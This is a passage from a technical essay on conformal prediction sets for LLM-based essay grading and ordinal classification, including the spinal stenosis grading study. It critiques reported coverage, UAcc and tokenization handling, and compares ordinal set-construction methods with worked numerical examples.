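| ASAP Prompt 1 | Llama-2 7B | 0.54 | 0.82 | 91% | 2.74 | 1.08 |
| ASAP Prompt 1 | Llama-3 8B | 0.54 | 0.80 | 91% | 2.81 | 1.07 |
| TOEFL11 | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 89% | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| TOEFL11 | Llama-3 8B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 89% | 1.29 | 1.17 |
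| Cambridge-FCE | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.16 | 95% | 2.30 | 0.74 |
| Cambridge-FCE | Llama-3 8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 88% | 1.74 | 0.87 |

On ASAP, Llama-3 matches the human grade exactly on 54% of essays, and its prediction sets contain on average just under three of the eleven possible grades. On TOEFL11, the average set contains 1.29 bands, so at least 71% of essays get a single band if no set is empty. Qwen's sets on Cambridge are much less useful. They contain an average of 2.30 of the three bands, so at least 30% of them include all three.

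The paper attributes Llama's better results to a stronger model, yet on ASAP the older and smaller Llama-2 has a slightly higher kappa than Llama-3 and slightly smaller prediction sets. Neither difference means much with 267 test essays. An ensemble of neural networks from 2016 had already reached this level of agreement on the same prompt, with a kappa of 0.821, so the study's contribution is the prediction sets.

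The Cambridge kappas are strikingly low for an accuracy of about 66%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the small corpus and the original 40-point scale, on which a one-band error spans many points. But kappa is calculated here over three bands, so those points don't affect it, and a one-band error carries the same penalty as on TOEFL11. If the three bands were equally common in both the human grades and the model's, a kappa of 0.28 would require about six in ten of Llama-3's errors to be jumps between low and high, which is hard to believe. Uneven class sizes are a more likely cause. If two thirds of the essays were "medium", a program that always answered "medium" would be right about as often as these models but have a kappa of 0. Karim and colleagues say their cut-offs balance the classes, but they give no counts.

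### Can chance explain 95% and 88%?

According to the paper, coverage is within one percentage point of 90% on every dataset. The ASAP and TOEFL11 rows match this claim, but in the Cambridge rows coverage is 95% for Qwen and 88% for Llama-3.

Some of this is noise. With 373 calibration and 373 test essays, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, according to the Beta calculation from the last section. Roughly one split in four would produce coverage as low as Llama-3's 88%, or lower.

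Qwen's 95% coverage is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's threshold is the 336th smallest of the 373 calibration nonconformity scores, which is also the 38th largest. Coverage that rounds to 95% or more means that at most 20 test essays scored above this threshold. That happens exactly when the calibration half contains at least 38 of the 58 essays with the highest scores among all 746 calibration and test essays. A random split would put about 29 of them there, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and the chance of 38 or more is about 1%.

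The results table has seven rows, so the chance that coverage in at least one of them is this far above the expected level is still at most 7%. An unlucky split doesn't explain the result very well, though, since both models graded the same essays and their coverage went in opposite directions. Tied scores could also be the cause, because ties can only add coverage. Karim and colleagues could settle this without any new training by reshuffling the 746 essays a hundred times and recomputing the threshold each time.

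The paper also describes the threshold as the plain 90% quantile of the calibration scores, without the correction for the new essay. For Cambridge-FCE, this means using the 336th score instead of the 337th, which lowers expected coverage from 90.1% to 89.8%. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but the guarantee of at least 90% doesn't strictly hold.

### UAcc and what it leaves out

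The last column of the results is uncertainty-aware accuracy, or UAcc, which combines accuracy and set size in one number:

UAcc = accuracy × √(K / average set size)

K is the number of grades on the scale. For Llama-3 on ASAP, 0.54 × √(11/2.81) = 1.07, as in the table. A model that is always right and always returns one grade gets the maximum value, √K. This maximum is 3.32 on ASAP and 1.73 on the three-band corpora, so values from different scales aren't comparable.

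Karim and colleagues take the measure from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, where the formula is different. The original divides by the set size itself:

UAcc = accuracy × √K / average set size

Halving the set size doubles UAcc under the original formula but raises the essay paper's version by only 41%. The choice of formula can change a ranking. In the table, Llama-3 has a higher UAcc on ASAP than on Cambridge-FCE (1.07 against 0.87), but the original formula reverses the order (0.64 against 0.66). The later version of the benchmarking paper drops UAcc and reports accuracy, set size and coverage separately.

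Coverage appears in neither formula. If Llama-3 returned only its most probable band for every Cambridge script, its coverage would fall to 66%, equal to its accuracy, but its UAcc would rise from 0.87 to 0.66 × √3 = 1.14. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, reports coverage next to set size because a model can shrink its sets by breaking the coverage requirement. The two Cambridge rows show a mild form of this problem. The models have nearly the same accuracy, and Llama-3's higher UAcc comes from its smaller sets, which are partly due to its lower coverage (88% instead of 95%).

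Karim and colleagues also conclude from UAcc that nearly 20% fewer essays would go to manual review with Llama-2 than with Qwen, because Llama-2's sets on ASAP are 0.8 grades smaller on average. The number of essays to review depends on how many sets contain more than one grade, which the average size doesn't determine. If all of Llama-2's sets had two or three grades and all of Qwen's had three or four, a teacher would have to read every essay with either model.

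### From the next token to a grade

The formula for label probabilities in the first section used the digit tokens alone. A fuller reading of the next-token probabilities takes four steps:

1. End the prompt where the grade belongs. Karim and colleagues instruct the model to read the essay and output a single number or band.
2. Compute the softmax over the whole vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.
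3. For each grade, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that write it, such as "4", " 4" with a leading space, and "four".
4. Divide each sum by the total for all the grades, so that the results add up to 1.

Here is an invented example on a five-point scale:

| Grade | Digit | Digit with leading space | Word | Sum | Sum divided by total | Using the bare digit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
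| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.257 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

Ignoring the variants can distort the grade probabilities unless every grade splits its probability among them in the same proportions. In this example, the model puts a larger share of grade 3's probability on the word "three" than of grade 4's on "four", so counting only the digits underestimates grade 3. With a minimum probability of 0.25, grade 3 enters the prediction set only if the variants are included.

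Without step 3, a set can also list the same answer twice. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, built sets directly from the vocabulary. When they asked for the atomic number of oxygen, the set contained " 8", " eight" and " the", which is one answer in two spellings plus the start of a longer sentence.

Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have a single token for a space followed by a digit. The Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 tokenizers make the space a separate token. If the prompt for one of these models ends in "Grade:", the most likely next token may well be the space, with very little probability on any digit. Adding the space to the end of the prompt usually fixes this.

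### The probability that step 4 throws away

The grades in the example have 70% of the probability, and step 4 discards the other 30% without keeping a record of it. The discarded share can be much larger. If a page is blank and the model is about to write that it can't grade it, the grades might have only 2%, and the page could still get the same prediction set as an ordinary essay.

The coverage guarantee still holds, but a teacher would want to know about such a page. One option is to skip step 4 and calibrate on the raw sums. The blank page then has a tiny probability on every grade, so it is likely to get an empty set, which is at least a visible warning. Another is to send a teacher every essay whose total probability on the grades is below, say, 50%. The school has to fix that cut-off in advance and apply it to the calibration essays too. The guarantee then covers the essays that meet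 the cut-off.

Fine-tuning should make the problem rarer than it is with judges that are only prompted, because training on thousands of examples that end in a valid grade pushes nearly all the probability onto the label tokens.

### When a grade takes two tokens

Karim and colleagues rely on the tokenizer to make each grade a single token, so that the next-token distribution can serve as an 11-way classifier. This is easy to arrange for the bands and for grades 2 to 9, but for grades 10, 11 and 12 it depends on the model. Llama-3's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, so each of these grades is one token. The tokenizers of Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 split every number into single digits, so all three grades start with the token "1".

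When a tokenizer splits grades into digits, the first token alone doesn't distinguish 10, 11 and 12. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.45 for "1", 0.30 for "9", 0.20 for "8" and 0.05 for "7". After a "1", its probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "0", 0.3 for "1" and 0.1 for "2".

| Grade | First token only, rescaled to sum to 1 | Product of both tokens |
|---|---|---|
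| 7 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.105 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.158 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.270 |
| 11 | 0.237 | 0.135 |
| 12 | 0.237 | 0.045 |

The first-token reading assigns the 0.45 to each of the grades 10, 11 and 12, so they tie for the highest probability, although the model's most probable grade is 9. With a minimum probability of 0.12, this reading gives the set {9, 10, 11, 12}, while the products of the token probabilities give {8, 9, 10, 11}. Sets built from first tokens still reach their coverage, but they always include either all of the top three grades or none of them.

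The paper doesn't explain how it obtained eleven separate probabilities from Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. Splitting numbers into digits can't be the only reason Qwen's prediction sets are larger on ASAP, because Llama-2 splits them too and has the smallest sets in the table. A user can check in a minute whether a model splits grades by passing each grade to its tokenizer and counting the tokens.

The simplest remedy is to replace the grades with single letters, from A for 2 to K for 12, and explain the code in the prompt or teach it by fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, though, a model may handle the unfamiliar code less well than ordinary grades.

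The other remedy is to multiply token probabilities, as in the last column. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) does this for short exam answers on scales that run up to 10. The model outputs a short structured record containing the grade and the maximum grade. For each possible grade, the method feeds the model the whole record with that grade filled in and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A softmax over these totals gives the label probabilities. Because the record continues after the grade, the totals also distinguish a 1 from the beginning of a 10. If the output is only a number, the user has to include whatever ends it, such as a line break, or the probability of grade 1 will include that of grade 10.

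### Reasoning before the grade

When a model writes out its reasoning before grading, as in the work of Sheng and colleagues, the label probabilities depend on both the essay and the reasoning it happened to write.

Suppose that in half of its attempts at grading an essay, a judge focuses on the weak structure and then assigns 95% probability to grade 3. In the other half, it focuses on the good vocabulary and assigns 97% to grade 4. Averaged over attempts, the two grades are about equally likely, but any single attempt puts nearly all the probability on one grade and will usually produce a set with only that grade.

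The guarantee still holds with this randomness as long as every calibration essay goes through the same procedure, one attempt each. The threshold will be looser because some calibration essays had a confident wrong attempt, and the same essay can get {3} on one run and {4} on the next. Averaging the label probabilities over several attempts makes the sets steadier but takes several times the compute. Each judge has to be tested to see whether reasoning produces better sets than a direct grade. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) compares uncertainty measures on 14 grading questions, some from ASAP, both with the grade given outright and with reasoning first.

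### When the API returns a short list, or nothing

A school that runs an open model on its own computers can read every token's probability. A school that uses a model through a provider's API sees only what the provider returns. In 2024, Ye and colleagues listed the lack of access to logits in models such as ChatGPT as the first limitation of their method. Some providers now return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses these to compute conformal scores for GPT-family models. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so the school should check before it collects calibration grades.

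The few most probable tokens are often enough to decide which grades belong in the prediction set. Suppose an API returns only "4" at 0.90, "3" at 0.07, "5" at 0.02, "four" at 0.004 and a line break at 0.002. Grades 1 and 2 are missing, so neither can have a probability above 0.002. If the threshold keeps grades with a probability of at least 0.12, both are excluded whatever their exact values.

The missing values start to matter when the judge is overconfident. Raikote and colleagues report that fine-tuned graders gave their answer a probability of about 0.99 even when it was wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B likewise put nearly all its probability on one class when predicting review ratings. If such a judge is confidently wrong on more than one essay in ten, 90% coverage requires a minimum probability far below 0.01,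 perhaps below every probability on the list.

The safe rule is to assign a missing grade probability 0, and so a nonconformity score of 1, in both calibration and new essays. The guarantee then holds in full. If the human grade is missing for more than about 10% of the calibration essays, the threshold becomes 1 and every set contains every grade, so the sets are valid but uninformative.

If calibration essays are dropped because their human grade is not among the tokens kept, the coverage guarantee applies only to essays whose grade is. Kotla and Kotla prove that coverage over all cases is then at least (1 − α) × p, where p is the share whose true label is among the tokens kept. With a 90% coverage target and p = 0.95, the guarantee drops to 85.5%.

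### Sampling as a substitute

A user who cannot see the judge's label probabilities can estimate them by asking for a grade many times and counting the answers. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many samples this takes. The standard error of a frequency over N samples is at most 0.5/√N. For the estimate to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, 1.96 × 0.5/√N must be at most 0.01, which gives √N = 98 and N = 9,604 samples per question.

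Conformal prediction depends only on how the scores rank, so Su and colleagues used just about 30 samples per question. Answer counts often tie, so they broke ties with two more terms: the entropy of the sampled answers and each answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent one. Entropy is high when the samples disagree, which helps separate hard questions from easy ones. On trivia questions with Llama-2 13B and an error rate of 0.25, their sets averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.59 for ordinary split conformal prediction using the model's own probabilities. On a second question dataset, at an error rate of 0.35, their sets were larger, averaging 5.33 answers compared with 4.61.

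More recent work has focused on the problem that the right answer may never appear among the samples, which Su and colleagues handled with an infinite score. If that happens for 15% of the questions, no set drawn from the samples can reach 90% coverage. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) states that the coverage target has to be below the share of calibration questions whose correct answer was sampled. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) computes the lowest achievable error rate and guarantees coverage only for error rates above it, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives a similar lower bound. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) marks questions whose correct answer was never sampled as uncoverable.

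Grading doesn't have this limit, because the full list of possible grades is known beforehand. A grade that was never sampled has frequency 0 but can still enter the set if the threshold is loose enough. The sets then become large, and this happens quickly with few samples. If the judge's probability for the human grade is 7%, that grade is absent from ten samples 48% of the time and from thirty samples 11% of the time.

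In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven open models decided whether a pupil's answer met a rubric item, yes or no, with five samples of each decision. The five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases. The majority was right at most 78.3% of the time in any reported condition, so at least 21.7% of the majority decisions were wrong. Even if the majority was wrong in every split vote, at least 11% of all decisions were unanimous and wrong. The human verdict has a frequency of 0 in those cases, so at α = 0.1 a single threshold for all cases would be 1, and every set would contain both yes and no.

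In the same study, asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 gave the best-calibrated results, with an expected calibration error of 0.166, against 0.229 for voting and 0.235 for token probabilities. Better calibration doesn't necessarily make these self-reports more useful for conformal prediction, which needs only a good ranking. Token probabilities were better than self-reports at ranking right decisions above wrong ones for the larger models on two of the three datasets, but worse for the smaller models on all three. A school with access to both could build prediction sets from each and keep whichever are smaller, as long as it makes the choice on a separate batch of graded answers.

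### Which answers a teacher still has to read

Karim and colleagues propose treating a set with one grade as a sign of high certainty and sending larger sets to a teacher. But even with 90% coverage overall, the single grades can be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 60% of essays get one grade, which is correct 85% of the time, and the other 40% get larger sets, which contain the human grade 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but 15% of the grades that no teacher looks at are wrong. The school has to measure the accuracy of its single-grade sets separately.

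Raikote and colleagues control that quantity more directly, without conformal prediction. They fit a temperature on graded answers to lower the 0.99 confidences, then accept the judge's grade when its confidence is above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off so that the accepted grades meet a reliability target on the calibration answers, and teachers grade the rest. On three sets of short answers, the system graded between 35% and 65% of the answers automatically with a kappa of at least 0.80. Because they search many cut-offs on only a few hundred answers, the accepted grades can meet the target partly by luck, and no proof like the one in the last section bounds the error on new answers.

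Their system also retrains the judge on the teachers' corrections, which makes it harder to add prediction sets. Each round produces a different judge, so the old threshold no longer applies. The corrected answers can't be used to set a new one, because they are the answers the judge was unsure about and it has now trained on them. The school would also need teachers to grade a random sample of all the answers, including ones the judge was confident about, and keep that sample out of the training.

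## Spinal stenosis grading: sets that skip a grade

Karim and colleagues built their essay sets with the one-minus-probability score, which depends only on a grade's own label probability. In the worked example, this score gave the set {1, 4, 5}. If a school shuffled the names of the five grades in every answer, for example calling each 1 a 4 and each 3 a 5, the calibration scores and threshold would stay the same, and every set would contain the same grades under their new names.

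The gap is clearest when a judge puts most of its probability on the two ends of the scale. If its probabilities for grades 1 to 5 are 0.45, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.43, keeping every grade with a probability of at least 0.12 gives the set {1, 5}. A gap like this needs two peaks, meaning a grade that is less probable than some grade below it and some grade above it. When the probabilities rise to one peak and then fall, the set is contiguous at any cut-off.

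Several researchers regard gaps in a prediction set as a defect. In *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2024) make contiguity the first of their three conditions for an ordinal prediction set because, they argue, no real ordinal problem calls for skipping the middle grade. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification*, Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2023) give the example of a shop that recommends shoes in sizes 4, 8 and 9 to the same customer. A teacher who receives {1, 5} has a similar problem, since it is hard to see how an answer could deserve a 1 or a 5 but not a 3.

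Gaps also make set size a less reliable measure of uncertainty. The sets {1, 5} and {4, 5} both contain two grades, so a school that sends answers with large sets to a teacher would treat them alike. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, make this point with doctors who disagree about a patient with advanced melanoma. Some expect survival of less than a year, others well over five. A set with only those two categories looks fairly certain, even though the doctors strongly disagree.

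The gap can be useful, though. Suppose a fluent answer may have missed the question, and the rubric gives it a 1 if it did and a 4 or 5 if it didn't. The set {1, 4, 5} helps the teacher see that the grade depends on whether the answer missed the question. Filling the gap produces a set of all five grades, the same as for a rambling answer that the judge has no idea how to grade. A school can show the teacher the original set and measure uncertainty by the distance between its lowest and highest grades.

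### Filling the gap

A school that wants contiguous sets can simply add the missing grades, and this never lowers coverage. The proof takes two lines. Let C be the original set and C⁺ the set of all grades from the lowest to the highest in C:

1. C⁺ contains every grade in C.
2. So whenever C contains the human grade Y, C⁺ does too, and P(Y ∈ C⁺) ≥ P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

*Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (Chakraborty, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same filled-in set through multiple testing. The method computes a conformal p-value for each grade, then tests the grades from the bottom of the scale upward, rejecting each one until it reaches a grade with a p-value above α. It then does the same from the top downward, and the grades that neither pass rejects form the prediction interval. For the second new answer, only grades 1, 4 and 5 have p-values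 above 0.1, so both passes stop at the first grade they test and the interval is the whole scale. Testing five hypotheses usually calls for a stricter cut-off on each, but α needs no correction here because only one grade can be the human grade, so a wrong rejection is possible in only one test.

Dey and colleagues object that filling the gaps makes the sets larger. In their shoe-size example, it turns a set of three sizes into a set of six. Coverage can also rise well above the target. Chakraborty and colleagues accordingly prove an upper bound on coverage for the sets with gaps but not for the intervals.

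The excess coverage is avoidable if the school calibrates the filled-in sets themselves. As the threshold loosens, a filled-in set can only grow, so each grade has a definite point at which it enters. That point works as a nonconformity score:

score of grade y = 1 − min(highest probability among grades ≤ y, highest probability among grades ≥ y)

For the second new answer, grades 2 and 3 now score 0.85 because they enter along with grade 1. No grade scores higher than it did under the one-minus-probability score, so the new threshold is the same or stricter. How much this helps depends on how often the human grade fell in a gap on the calibration answers.

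Chakraborty and colleagues compared their sets and intervals with Ordinal APS, the older method for ordered grades. They used logistic regression on simulated data and on 1,908 traffic accidents in Leeds, graded as mild, serious or fatal. In one simulation, the sets with gaps were the smallest, followed by those of Ordinal APS and then the intervals.

In another simulation, Ordinal APS fell far short of its target coverage when the input had many dimensions. The cause is probably a mistake in the implementation, because the method's coverage proof holds for any classifier and any input, and such a large shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance over 500 repetitions.

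### Growing the set outward

*Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz, 2022) introduced ordinal APS for grading spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that presses on the spinal cord or nerve roots. The first test of the method did not use a language model. Ordinal APS starts with the most probable grade and repeatedly adds whichever neighbour of the current set has the higher probability.

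For the second new answer, with label probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30 for grades 1 to 5, it runs as follows:

1. Start with grade 4, the most probable. The total is 0.40.
2. The neighbours are grade 3 (0.10) and grade 5 (0.30). Add 5, for a total of 0.70.
3. The set has reached the top of the scale, so the only neighbour is grade 3. Add it, for a total of 0.80.
4. Add grade 2, for a total of 0.85.
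5. Add grade 1, for a total of 1.00.

A grade's nonconformity score can be the total at which it enters the set, so grade 4 scores 0.40 and grade 1 scores 1.00. To calibrate, the school computes this score for the human grade of each calibration answer and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, as before.

No threshold can produce {1, 4, 5}. Grade 1 is the third most probable grade but enters the set last, because grades 2 and 3 lie between it and grades 4 and 5. With a threshold of 0.80, the set is {3, 4, 5}, which has as many grades as {1, 4, 5} but a total probability of 0.80 instead of 0.85. If the judge's probabilities were right, requiring a contiguous set would lower coverage on this answer by five percentage points.

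Counting the top grade's own probability can leave a confident answer with an empty set. For example, if the judge gives the right grade a probability of 0.97, that grade scores 0.97, which is above a threshold of 0.95. Lu and colleagues avoid this by defining the set as the shortest interval whose total probability reaches the threshold, including the grade that takes the total past it. With a threshold of 0.75, their rule gives {3, 4, 5} for the second new answer, while the first rule gives {4, 5}. Both rules keep the coverage guarantee as long as the school uses the same one for calibration and for new answers. Mixing them makes the sets too large or too small.

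The paper's pseudocode starts the running total at 0 instead of at the top grade's probability. Taken literally, it would add a second grade to every set at any threshold of 0 or more, which doesn't fit the average of 1.28 grades per set that Lu and colleagues report, so the starting value is worth checking before copying the pseudocode.

### 409 patients and 6,093 gradings

The grader in the study was DeepSPINE, a pair of neural networks that read MRI scans of the lower back. One network finds and labels the vertebrae and discs. The other grades stenosis at each disc in three places, the central canal and the nerve openings on either side, so a patient can have up to 18 gradings. The grades are 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe). A program extracted the human grades by searching radiologists' reports for keywords, so the coverage figures also depend on how well that search worked.

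Lu and colleagues used scans from 409 patients, with 6,093 gradings. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated on a random 5% of the patients (about 20 people and 300 gradings) and tested on the rest. They compared Ordinal APS with the one-minus-probability score and with a method based on the cumulative distribution, which widens an interval around the most probable grade in steps of cumulative probability.

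At α = 0.1, all three methods reached about 90% coverage. Prediction sets averaged 1.28 grades for both ordinal APS and the one-minus-probability score, and 3.44 for the cumulative method, which mostly returned all four grades. The cumulative method's sets are probably so large because the classifier is confident. If it gives 97% to "none", the other three grades share the last 3% of the cumulative scale, so an interval wide enough to include one of them is almost wide enough to include all three.

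Coverage varied between trials with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The Beta calculation gives about 1.7 points for 300 independent gradings, and the observed spread is what about 130 would give. Gradings from one patient are related because they share a scan and a radiologist's report, so the calibration set holds less information than the same number of independent gradings would. The theorem in the paper assumes independent gradings. The same problem applies to a school that calibrates on several essays from each pupil.

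### Why two different scores gave the same sets

Ordinal APS and the one-minus-probability score returned identical sets for nearly every grading. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of grades and the model's accuracy, which together make two-peaked probabilities very rare.

That explains why neither method left gaps, but not why the sets had the same size. The two methods can still give different sets when the probabilities have a single peak. Suppose the classifier gives 0.85 to "none", 0.10 to "mild" and 0.05 to "moderate". Keeping only grades with a probability of at least 0.12 gives {none}, while growing the set until its total probability reaches 0.88 gives {none, mild}.

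The two rules agree when nearly all the probability lies on two neighbouring grades. The second grade's probability is then about 1 minus the first's, so "the second grade has at least 0.12" and "the first grade has at most 0.88" are nearly the same condition. An accurate classifier on a four-point scale probably produces such probabilities most of the time.

The sets will differ when the probability is spread over three or more grades or has two peaks. Lu and colleagues expect that to happen on scales with more categories, but it can happen with four. Haas and colleagues trained a network to sort breast-tissue images into four ordered classes, from normal to invasive cancer. The network was right 84% of the time, but only about a third of its probability distributions had a single peak. The one-minus-probability sets at α = 0.1 scored 0.15 on a measure of gaps that runs from 0 (none) to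 1. Many of the extra peaks must have been too small to affect the sets, but some clearly caused gaps.

### From 98.6% to 83.2% down the spine

The 90% average combines very different results from different parts of the spine. The table gives results at α = 0.1 for each disc, ordered from the top of the lower back to the bottom. Each disc is named after the vertebrae above and below it.

| Disc | Average severity (0 to 3) | Coverage, one-minus-probability | Coverage, Ordinal APS | Average set size, Ordinal APS |
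|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12–L1 | 0.04 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.04 |
| L1–L2 | 0.18 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 1.12 |
| L2–L3 | 0.48 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 1.26 |
| L3–L4 | 0.75 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 1.42 |
| L4–L5 | 1.06 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 1.48 |
| L5–S1 | 0.71 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 1.41 |

The sets miss the radiologist's grade 1.4% of the time at the top disc and 16.8% of the time at L4–L5. The misses are concentrated at the discs where severe stenosis is most likely. Two thirds of gradings are "none", and most discs near the top are easy cases of that grade. These easy gradings help bring the overall rate to 90% with a threshold that is too strict for the lower discs. The sets grow from 1.04 to 1.48 grades further down, but not enough to make up the difference.

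Coverage was also lower for "mild" and "moderate" cases than for "none" and "severe". Taking the order of the grades into account doesn't help with either problem, since Ordinal APS has the same uneven coverage as the simpler score. Calibrating separately for each disc is the obvious remedy, but it leaves fewer gradings for setting each threshold.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether large sets pick out scans that deserve a second look. They averaged the set sizes for each patient and took the 70 patients with the highest averages. Of these, 17 had a significant imaging anomaly, as defined by an experienced neuroradiologist: 11 had scans distorted by metal implants, 4 had scans blurred by movement, one had a large tumour and one had a severe congenital abnormality. A random sample of 70 patients had 5 anomalies, all of them metal implants, and the difference is significant at the 5% level.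 Most of the flagged patients had no such anomaly, so a large average set is a reason to look at the scan but doesn't provide a diagnosis.

### The shortest interval

Growing a prediction set outward one grade at a time can extend it in the wrong direction. Haas and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35 for grades 1 to 5. Ordinal APS starts at grade 3, then adds grades 2 and 1, because 0.12 and 0.09 are both more than grade 4's 0.04. Grade 5 can enter only after grade 4, so it enters last despite its probability of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.75, the set includes all five grades, although {3, 4, 5} totals 0.79.

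Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification*, search directly for the shortest interval that contains an item's most probable grade and has a total probability at or above the threshold. Their algorithm moves the upper end of the interval up the scale one grade at a time, and after each step raises the lower end as far as the threshold allows. Each end passes each grade at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of grades.

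However, the coverage guarantee is weaker than that of Ordinal APS. The usual proof requires nested sets, meaning that a looser threshold never removes a grade. Ordinal APS as described above only adds grades as the threshold loosens, but the shortest interval can shift and drop grades. In the example, the algorithm returns {1, 2, 3} at a threshold of 0.60, with a total of 0.61, but {3, 4, 5} at 0.65. A human grade of 2 is therefore covered at 0.60 but not at the looser threshold.

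Zhang and colleagues prove coverage under the assumption that a grade's probability never increases with its distance from the most probable grade. The assumption also compares grades on opposite sides of the most probable one, so two grades at the same distance must have equal probabilities. Real judges will almost never meet this condition exactly. Experiments provide some evidence in its place. Coverage on the calibration data rose steadily with the threshold, and measured coverage was between 90.2% and 90.3% on all four datasets at α = 0.1.

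| Dataset | Average set size, Ordinal APS | Average set size, shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor temperatures | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Ages from photographs (UTKFace) | 32.0 | 29.8 |
| Avocado prices | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Ages from photographs (IMDB) | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The sets shrank by 14% on average, mostly because of the avocado price dataset. On the other three datasets they shrank by 3% to 7%. The new algorithm also ran about 10 to 22 times faster. A variant that subtracts a small penalty for each extra label in the interval brought the average reduction to 15%.

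These scales have dozens of labels, so an interval can be much longer than necessary. On four grades, Lu and colleagues found that growing the set outward usually gave the same result as an exact search, so a school with a five-point scale will probably gain less from this method than the avocado figures suggest.

### Forcing a single peak

Dey and colleagues change the classifier, rather than the sets, so that its probabilities always have a single peak. The one-minus-probability sets then have no gaps, except possibly when grades tie, and even then the shortest of the tied sets is contiguous.

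They guarantee a single peak by rebuilding the last layer of the network. On a five-point scale, it works in four steps:

1. The network outputs five numbers. The first can be anything, and a fixed function makes the other four zero or positive.
2. A running sum turns them into a sequence that never decreases. For example, −2, 1, 1.5, 1 and 2 become −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5.
3. Each logit is minus the distance of its value from zero: −2, −1, −0.5, −1.5 and −3.5. The logits rise until the sequence crosses zero and fall afterwards.
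4. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.27, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.02.

The network can still represent any single-peaked distribution, because it learns where the sequence crosses zero and how large each step is. After training, any nonconformity score gives the usual coverage guarantee. Dey and colleagues use adaptive prediction sets, which add grades in order of probability, and bound the size of the set. If the model's cumulative probabilities are never off by more than δ, the set is no larger than the best possible contiguous set at a coverage of 1 − α + 4δ + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target with δ = 0.01 and a thousand calibration items, that coverage is about 94%. In image experiments that included age estimation and medical pictures, their sets were 8% smaller than those of the best competing methods.

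The restriction can hurt when the true distribution has two peaks or when the model learns less well under it. Haas and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without the forced single peak on three image datasets. The restricted version was less accurate on all three, at 66% against 84% on breast-tissue images, 48% against 52% on retina scans and 50% against 58% on age prediction. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that some ordered labels, such as the day of the week of an event, shouldn't have a single peak. The fluent answer that may have missed the question is another example.

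### Growing from the median

Haas and colleagues use the ranked probability score, which weather forecasters have known since 1969, as the nonconformity score. Write F(k) for the total probability of grades 1 to k. If y were the human grade, a perfect forecast would have F(k) equal to 0 for k below y and 1 from y upward. The score is the average squared difference between the two:

RPS(y) = [ (F(1) − s₁)² + … + (F(K − 1) − s_(K−1))² ] / (K − 1), with s_k = 1 if k ≥ y and 0 otherwise.

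The sets can't have gaps. Moving from grade y to grade y + 1 changes only one term of the score's sum, from (F(y) − 1)² to F(y)², so the score changes by (2F(y) − 1)/(K − 1). This change is negative when F(y) is below a half and positive when it is above. The score therefore falls until the median grade and rises after it, so the grades that score below any threshold are consecutive. The usual coverage guarantee applies without any assumption about the judge.

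The table below lists the four scores for the second new answer. Each column has its own threshold, so only the order within a column matters.

| Grade | Label probability | One-minus-probability | Filled-in | Ordinal APS, own probability counted | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
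| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

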